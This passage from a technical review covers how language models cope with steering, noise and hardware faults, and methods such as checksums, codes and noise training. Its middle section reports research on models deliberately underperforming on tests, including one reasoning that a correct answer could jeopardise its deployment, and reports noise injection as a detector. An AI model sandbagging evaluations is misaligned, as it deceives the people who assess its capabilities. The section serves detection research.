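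A model doesn't need to detect the steering vector in its activations to restart an answer, because reading the off-topic text is enough. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. The steering vector therefore makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

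After the restart, the model has to stay on topic while the vector keeps pushing it away. To see how much the recent text helps, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text from 447 recoveries, scored for relevance on a separate scale:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a clean, on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
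| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could help the model more than an ordinary passage does, or from changes inside the network. Part of it may also be a selection effect, because an episode counted as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, while the continuations of the clean passages were not filtered in this way.

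### The features involved in restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for internal features that contribute to the restarts. They paired each question with its own answer or with the answer to another question, and found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between the two. In 146 episodes with a correction, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in comparable answers without a correction, and their activity fell afterwards.

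Setting all 26 features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as relevant as before. Removing random features of similar activity did not reduce the recoveries. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%. So the features contribute, but about three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Other features may cause most of the restarts, or they may compensate when these 26 are missing, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

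About half of the features were more active when the answer did not match the question, and the other half were less active, so McKenzie and colleagues avoid calling them detectors of off-topic text. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed the same, so a model can evidently learn the phrase "wait, that's not right" without getting better at correcting itself.

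### Later layers and later tokens

Correction within one forward pass would work very differently from these recoveries. Only the layers after the disturbance can respond, and they have to do so before the model chooses a token. They would have to bring the disturbed vector back towards its correct value without a correct copy to compare it with.

When a model corrects itself in later text, every layer runs again, including those before the disturbance, and the mistake is now part of the input. The model can compare what it has written with the question and correct the mistake without restoring any activation. In the steering experiments, the vector is just as large after the recovery as before, and it still affects the text. For example, the corrected explanation of probability included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, a rule from optics.

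The model can correct itself this way only if the error is visible in the text. It is unlikely to restart after a wrong number that looks plausible, and even after a correction, the wrong words remain in the context and in what the user reads.

A language model may correct itself more often under noise just because it makes more mistakes. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as it solved competition mathematics problems. The noisy model seemed to check its work more. They then started each problem with partly wrong working, so that the noisy and normal models faced the same visible errors. Both corrected about 83% of them. The noise had produced more mistakes for the model to notice, with no sign that it made the model better at fixing them.

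### Noise that raises a test score

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually lowers its test score, but it can raise the score of a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Sandbagging matters because companies and governments use tests to judge how dangerous a model is. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed using noise to detect it. They reasoned that noise should almost never make a model much better if it is already doing its best. A sandbagging model, however, must have both the ability to answer and some mechanism that suppresses the answer. Noise may break the mechanism while leaving enough of the ability intact for the score to rise.

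Refusals of harmful requests can also weaken under noise, as Shahani and Scheutz found in most of the open-weight models they tested.

Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, with five random draws, and divided the best score by the score without noise. They tested three ways of making a model underperform. Some models were told to answer wrongly. Others were "password-locked", or trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. In the third case, Mistral Large was told to do its best but was also given a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well.

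| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (ARC) | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, mathematics (GSM8K) | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics (GSM8K) | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

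The ratio was significantly higher for the underperforming model in all 17 combinations of model and instruction-based test that had repeated measurements. In the most realistic case, Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems after reading the note, while two versions with added noise scored 100%. Without noise, the model's written reasoning sometimes included the claim that a right answer might jeopardise its deployment. The reasoning of those two noisy versions never mentioned the incentive. But the sample is small, and the researchers made sure the model read the note before every problem.

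Ratios were often slightly above 1 even for models performing at full ability, partly because picking the best of hundreds of noisy versions favours lucky ones. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 60% by about 5 points.

On multiple-choice tests, noise can also raise a score without revealing any ability, by turning deliberate wrong answers into guesses. Phi-3-medium's score rose by a factor of 10.29, and since no score can exceed 100%, it must have started below 10%. Guessing would score about 25%, which is at least 2.5 times higher. The mathematics results are more convincing because guessing hardly helps there.

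*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that the suppressing mechanism may be crude. When Llama-3-8B was told to do badly on ten-option questions, it chose option E 51.2% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. When Cacioli rotated the options so that every letter had a different answer beside it, the model still chose E 49.9% of the time. It was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was now E, but on only 4.3% of those whose correct answer was now A.

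When told to do badly, this model seems mostly to have drifted towards a few answer positions, although it kept the same letter on individual questions only 37.3% of the time. If it had identified the right answer and avoided it, it would not have done well when that answer was E. Noise could raise the score of a model that favours certain letters by weakening that preference. Nobody has tested this, and the other two models in the study barely followed the instruction to do badly.

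### Later tests of the method

The best later test comes from an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team trained five models and another had to find out which were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that two models underperformed on some or all of the tests, while the other three were decoys. One of the two, Cedar, had learned in training to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The researchers tried noise only after the exercise, when they already knew which models were underperforming.

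The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread of the ratios in either group (0.116 and 0.076). If the ratios followed normal distributions, a cut-off of 1.08 would flag about 55% of the underperforming cases and 29% of the others. In models that were only instructed to do badly, the ratio had typically been around 2.

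Noise also raised some scores after the password had unlocked the models. A higher score may therefore only mean that the test had not brought out a model's full ability, even without deliberate underperformance. Training each model on a single worked example was more effective. It raised the score of Oak, the second underperforming model, by 35 percentage points on the one test where Oak underperformed, but it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points.

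*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three models trained to conceal something, such as the user's gender, from an auditor who questions them. Answers generated with activation noise did not significantly improve the auditor's success rate for any of them, even after a search for the best layer and noise strength for each model.

Noise may work best when the mechanism suppressing a model's performance is small and simple. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) examines such mechanisms in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the underperformance came from instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, it mostly depended on one direction in the residual stream. Resetting the stream along that direction in a single layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs.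 In a fourth type of underperformance, further training had made many middle layers rewrite the entire stream, and no such edit worked.

Tan and colleagues did not test noise, and their results do not clearly predict its effects. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random error has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A mechanism that a precise edit can disable may therefore survive a lot of random noise in the activations. Noise in the weights might still break it by disturbing the layers that write or read the direction it uses. A mechanism spread over many layers has no single weak point, but noise in all the weights disturbs every part of it.

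Adding noise can reveal sandbagging only if the ability being tested also remains largely intact, which Tice and colleagues expect to be harder on more demanding tasks. Suppose the noise completely disables the mechanism suppressing that ability but leaves each step of a solution with a 98% chance of being right. A one-step answer is nearly unaffected, but a 50-step solution is right only 36% of the time. If the model could solve 90% of such problems without noise but had been deliberately scoring 40%, the noise would lower its score to about 33%. The test would then not detect the sandbagging, even though the noise had stopped it.

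## How can a network be made to tolerate more faults?

### Copying neurons

The simplest way to make a network tolerate more faults is to copy its neurons. An engineer replaces a neuron with *N* identical copies that receive the same inputs, and divides each copy's output weights by *N*. The next layer then receives the same total as before. If one copy fails and outputs zero, the next layer loses only 1/*N* of the original neuron's contribution.

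Suppose the copies fail independently, each with probability *p*. The remaining signal averages 1 − *p* of the original, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For *p* = 0.01, this gives:

| Copies | Average signal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

Copying neurons makes the loss more predictable but doesn't reduce it on average. Raising all the output weights by about 1% would correct the average. The worst case hardly improves, because under El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound a network can tolerate *N* times as many crashes when its weights are *N* times smaller, but it also has *N* times as many neurons that could crash.

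The calculation also depends on the copies failing independently. They all give the same wrong output if they read the same wrong input, or if a program computes every copy from one stored set of weights and one of those weights is wrong. Even a weak correlation between failures limits the benefit. If the correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below 3.1%, however many copies there are.

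Averaging fails when a wrong value can be very large. If a flipped exponent bit turns one copy's output from 0.5 into 32,768, the average over 100 copies is about 328, but the median is still 0.5. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues therefore take the median over several copies of a whole network. If each copy has less than a 1/3 chance of exceeding the permitted error, the chance that the median exceeds it falls exponentially with the number of copies. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, their method required 20 copies to reduce this chance to 1 in 100,000. The part that computes the median can also fail, which is the same limit von Neumann found for voting.

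Running twenty copies of a large language model would take far too much computation, but running each calculation twice can be practical. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, does this for every operation during training and compares the results. Many training programs already recompute activations in the backward pass to save memory, so the system uses this second calculation as the check and runs the remaining duplicate calculations in idle GPU time. The overhead is 3% to 14%. A mismatch shows that there is a fault but not which result is right, and the check misses a defect that produces the same wrong number twice.

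### Estimating the damage in advance

Testing every possible combination of failed neurons is impossible in a network of any size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead estimate the average and the spread of the output error Δ when each neuron in a layer outputs zero with a small probability *p*:

average of Δ ≈ −*p* × Σ *y*_i (∂*F*/∂*y*_i)

variance of Δ ≈ *p* × Σ [*y*_i (∂*F*/∂*y*_i)]²

The product *y*_i (∂*F*/∂*y*_i), where *F* is the network's output and *y*_i is the output of neuron *i*, approximates how much *F* would drop under zero ablation of that neuron. With 100 equal copies, each product is 0.01, so the variance is 0.01 × 100 × 0.01² = 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 1%, as in the table. If one neuron supplies half of the signal and 99 others share the rest, the standard deviation rises to 5%, because the products are squared and the largest one contributes most of the variance.

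Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the probability of the loss reaching *ε* is at most the variance divided by (*ε* − average loss)². For 100 copies and a permitted loss of 5%, this bound is 0.0001/0.04², or 6.25%. The actual probability is 0.34%, well below this bound.

The proof assumes that failures are rare, that layers have at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The last assumption fails in a model with a super weight. In small networks trained with different rates of dropout, the variance formula ranked 96% of pairs correctly, while a worst-case bound misranked between a quarter and a third of them.

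Because the formula is cheap to compute, training can minimise it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add several penalties to the ordinary loss *L*:

*L* + *λ* Σ [*y*_i (∂*L*/∂*y*_i)]² + *μ* (max *W*_i / min *W*_i)² + *ψ* × smooth(*W*) + *ν* × max|*W*|

The *λ* term penalises the variance caused by failures. The *μ* term keeps *W*_i, the total size of neuron *i*'s incoming weights, similar across neurons. The *ψ* term keeps neighbouring neurons similar, and the *ν* term limits the size of the weights. Networks trained this way were about as resilient as those trained with dropout.

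A trained network can also be made more tolerant by spreading large activations across many channels. *Rotated Robustness* traced the rare catastrophic bit flips it found in OPT-125M to weights that multiply one extreme channel, whose value is about 6 while the others are within about 0.2 of zero. Its remedy is to rotate the activations and rotate the weights to match. For any rotation *R*, (*xR*)(*R*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*, so the output of a fault-free network stays the same. A rotation that spread the value 6 evenly over 768 channels would add about 0.2 to each, and the effect of a weight error through that value would be about 28 times smaller.

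### Training with noise

Noise during training can have much the same effect as these penalties. Bishop showed why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Suppose a network has the output *f*(*x*) and the target *t*, and each input receives independent noise with an average of zero and a small variance *σ*². Calling the noise vector *η*, the output is approximately

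*f*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *η* · ∇*f* + ½ *η*ᵀ*Hη*

where ∇*f* is the gradient and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting *t*, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

average squared error ≈ (*f*(*x*) − *t*)² + *σ*²|∇*f*|² + *σ*²(*f*(*x*) − *t*) tr *H*

Here tr *H* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*. In a well-fitted network, *f*(*x*) is close to the average target for *x*, so the last term cancels out over the data. That leaves the ordinary error plus *σ*²|∇*f*|², which penalizes the squared gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small input errors, so training with noise reduces the gain.

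The same argument applies to noise inside the network. Suppose a layer combines *N* neurons that carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance *σ*², using weights *w*_i that add up to 1. The penalty is *σ*² Σ *w*_i², which is smallest when every weight is 1/*N*. Training with noise therefore favours weighting the neurons equally, as an engineer would after copying a neuron.

Dropout adds noise proportional to each activation, so at a dropout rate *p* the penalty becomes *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ [*y*_i (∂*f*/∂*y*_i)]². This sum is essentially the one in the formula for random failures, which would explain why dropout and the special penalty worked about equally well.

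The derivation holds only for small noise, so it does not apply to a value of 32,768. A network can also make noise of a fixed size harmless by increasing its activations, but this would not help against faults that grow in proportion to the activations.

### Language models on noisy chips

Analog in-memory chips are the main practical reason to train language models with noise. These chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the currents through the cells add up to the weighted sum. Computing in memory saves the energy of moving weights to a processor, but the chip cannot set conductances exactly, so each weight has a small error that lasts as long as the weight is stored.

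In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two models to this kind of noise. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to reproduce the original's predictions while adding fresh noise to the copy's weights in every forward pass. They tested the copies on nine benchmarks with noise measured on a 64-core chip.

| Average accuracy | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
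|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Original, chip noise | 62.0% | 35.7% |
| Adapted, no noise | 68.4% | 43.2% |
| Adapted, chip noise | 66.2% | 40.9% |

The training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise, even though the adapted models' inputs and outputs were also rounded to 8 bits. On GSM8K mathematics problems, noise lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 79.9% to 58.5%, and the adapted version scored 71.4% with noise. Without noise, the adapted models were about two points less accurate than the originals. Adapting Phi-3-mini took some 230 hours on 96 older GPUs.

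In training, clipping the largest weights after every update helped more than adding noise. The chip assigns its highest conductance to the largest weight, so a single large weight squeezes the others into a small part of the range, where the noise is large compared with the signal. Reducing the largest weight from 1 to 0.25, for example, lets a weight of 0.1 use four tenths of the range instead of one tenth.

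Tolerance to rounding does not guarantee tolerance to noise. A version of Phi-3-mini with weights compressed to 4 bits scored 67.6% without chip noise but only 43.7% with it, far below the unprepared original. Training for noise did more to protect against rounding, as the noise-trained model still scored 66.6% after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that after compression, a noise-trained model's activations stayed close to their full-precision values in every layer, while an ordinary model's drifted.

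Training small add-on matrices, called adapters, takes fewer resources than retraining all the weights. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that training adapters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a reasoning task from 38.0% to 70.7% on simulated analog hardware. But the accuracy gap with the digital version shrank only from nearly 30 points to about 15, so roughly half of the gain came from learning the task better rather than from tolerating noise.

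The way a model generates text also affects how well it tolerates faults. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on a cluster of 16 analog chips, which did the matrix multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. With weights typically off by 15%, Llama's GSM8K score fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, and LLaDA's from 70.2% to 62.8%.

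Diffusion models can fill in high-confidence tokens first and leave uncertain ones until more of the text is in place. In a small diffusion model, Feng and colleagues forced the model to commit to a token either in the first round or eight rounds later. Waiting reduced the mismatch rate from 0.835 to 0.265. Drawing new noise for each round was no better than keeping the same noise throughout, so averaging over rounds did not explain the improvement.

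This tolerance takes more time and energy. With 64 rounds, LLaDA lost 40% of its score to noise, more than Llama did. With 512 rounds it lost only 4%, but each answer took nearly eight times as much time and energy. LLaDA and Llama also differ in their training data. In small models with matched training, the diffusion version tolerated 1.4 to 2.1 times as much noise, compared with 3 times for the two large models.

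### Error-correcting codes

Averaging *N* copies of a noisy continuous value reduces the noise only by a factor of √*N*, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 copies. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, reduce noise much more with a code based on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Different groups of cells have different spacings, and each group indicates only where the animal is within its own spacing.

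To encode a number *x* in this way, one divides it by several spacings *λ*_j that share no common factor, and keeps only the fractional parts:

*φ*_j = (*x*/*λ*_j) mod 1

With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 is represented by the fractions 1/3, 2/5 and 3/7. These three fractions distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 104. Adding spacings of 11 and 13 gives 15,015 combinations for the same 105 numbers, so most combinations match no valid number and a wrong fraction can be detected.

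The decoder gives every valid number *x* a score:

score(*x*) = Σ cos[2π(*x*/*λ*_j − *φ*_j)]

Without noise, all *M* terms are 1 for the right number, while for a wrong one they point in random directions and largely cancel. With ten spacings, the right number scores 10 and a wrong one typically scores about ±2. The network picks the number with the highest score and encodes it again, so old noise does not carry over into the next step. The proof also allows for noise in the neurons that decode and encode.

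Below a certain level of noise and of failed connections, adding neurons can make a computation of any length as reliable as desired. Above this threshold, the construction fails. If *ε* is the permitted error probability, the number of spacings needed is approximately

*M* ≈ e^(*aσ*²) (1 + 2*σ*²) ln(1/*ε*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each neuron and *a* is at least 4π², or about 39. Greater reliability is cheap: reducing *ε* from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles *M*. Noise is expensive, since raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies *M* by more than 13,000.

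Zlokapa and colleagues avoid such numbers by combining the code with copying, which reduces the noise before decoding. With 10 spacings and 3,000 copies of each, they estimate that a network could tolerate more noise and more failed connections than real neurons have. But it would need 30,000 neurons just to hold one encoded value. The construction works with a discrete set of values and assumes independent noise, and they simulated it on a two-bit multiplication. The construction proves that reliable computation with noisy neurons is possible, but it is not a practical design for a language model.

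Codes add much less overhead when they protect stored weights. GPU memory typically has 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes, too little to restore every bit after a large fault. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) uses these 2 bytes to protect only the range in which each number lies. If a fault moves a number into another range, the code identifies the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. Changes within a range stay uncorrected because they rarely matter. Llama-3.2-1B kept working with one in a million bits flipped, or about 16,000 flips per billion 16-bit weights. Without protection, most runs collapsed at a thousandth of that rate. The method needs no extra storage but requires a different memory controller.

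### Checks while the model runs

Comparing two sums can reveal a fault in a matrix multiplication *Y* = *AW*. If the multiplication is correct, adding up the rows of *A* and multiplying the result by *W* gives the sum of the rows of *Y*. Suppose the rows of *A* are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *W* are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of *A* add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by *W* gives (62, 72). The correct rows of *Y*, (19, 22) and (43, 50), also add up to (62, 72). If a fault changes 50 to 54, the rows of *Y* add up to (62, 76) instead, and the two sums no longer match.

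This checksum catches errors in arithmetic but not a weight that was already wrong, because both calculations use the same *W*. To catch wrong weights, the program has to save sums of the weights when it loads the model. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so the check needs a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the program wastes time on errors that the network would have tolerated. *ReaLM* (2025) addresses this problem by adjusting the check to how much error the model can tolerate.

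Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, compared checksums with a simpler test. In the matrix product *Y* = *AW*, no entry of *Y* can exceed the length of the longest row of *A* times that of the longest column of *W*, so any larger value must be wrong. This test added less than 5% to the running time, compared with 6% to 13% for checksums. In four ordinary models, it detected 99% as many faults as checksums did, and neither method raised a false alarm. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where even small errors matter, it detected only 55% as many. Both methods missed some low-order bit faults that later changed the generated text.

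Attention is harder to check because the softmax comes between its matrix multiplications. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes a single checksum for the entire calculation. This would add 5.3% to the area of a specialised chip and less than 1.9% to its energy use. On GPUs, *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums with limits on certain values, with an average overhead of 13.9%.

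An even simpler method is to limit the range of a layer's values. An engineer records the smallest and largest values each layer produces on sample inputs, and the program replaces anything outside that range. For example, if a layer normally stays between −1 and 5, a 9 becomes 0. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects only the most critical layers. Across seven language models, this reduced silent corruption by 92.9% at an average overhead of 3.4%.

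A range limit cannot catch a wrong value within the range, and massive activations make the range very wide. In Llama-2 7B, an error could be 10,000 times the size of a typical value without triggering a limit set for the whole layer. A tighter limit would remove the massive activations, which the model needs.

Huang and colleagues tested several cheaper measures, aimed at the stages and layers where their bit flips had done most harm:

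- **Selective checksums.** They checked only matrices that keep or reduce the width of their input, such as the down-projection. This recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy while covering about 31% of the multiplication work.
- **Generating the first token twice.** The model processes the last token of the prompt again and starts over if the two results differ. This detected 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. It misses errors in the key-value cache, which both passes read, and would also miss most faulty weights.
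- **Mixed precision.** They ran Phi's down-projections in the more resilient 8-bit integers. On BoolQ, accuracy with faults rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but without faults it fell from 84.00% to 82.93%.
- **More examples in the prompt.** With up to ten worked examples, Phi's accuracy on ARC under faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, at the cost of a longer prompt.

By these figures, mixed precision would have a net benefit on BoolQ only if faults affected more than 31% of the questions. Real faults are far rarer, so a check that leaves the intact model unchanged is the better choice on ordinary hardware.

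### Which method for which fault?

| Fault | What helps | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A few random neurons output zero | Copies, dropout | Range limits, since zero is usually a normal value |
| Every weight is slightly wrong | Training with noise, more rounds in a diffusion model | Checksums, which would raise constant alarms |
| One activation becomes enormous | Range limits, checksums, the median of several copies | The average of several copies, training with small noise |
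| A calculation gives a wrong but plausible number | Checksums, repeating the calculation | Range limits |
| A stored weight is wrong | Codes in memory, sums saved at loading | Repeating the calculation with the same weight |
| A chip makes the same mistake every time | Checksums, repeating the calculation on another chip | Repeating it on the same chip |

Detection is useful only if the system then responds correctly. Rerunning the step is enough to correct a soft error in an activation, but a fault in a stored weight requires reloading the model. If the alarm returns after that, the chip is probably defective and needs replacing.
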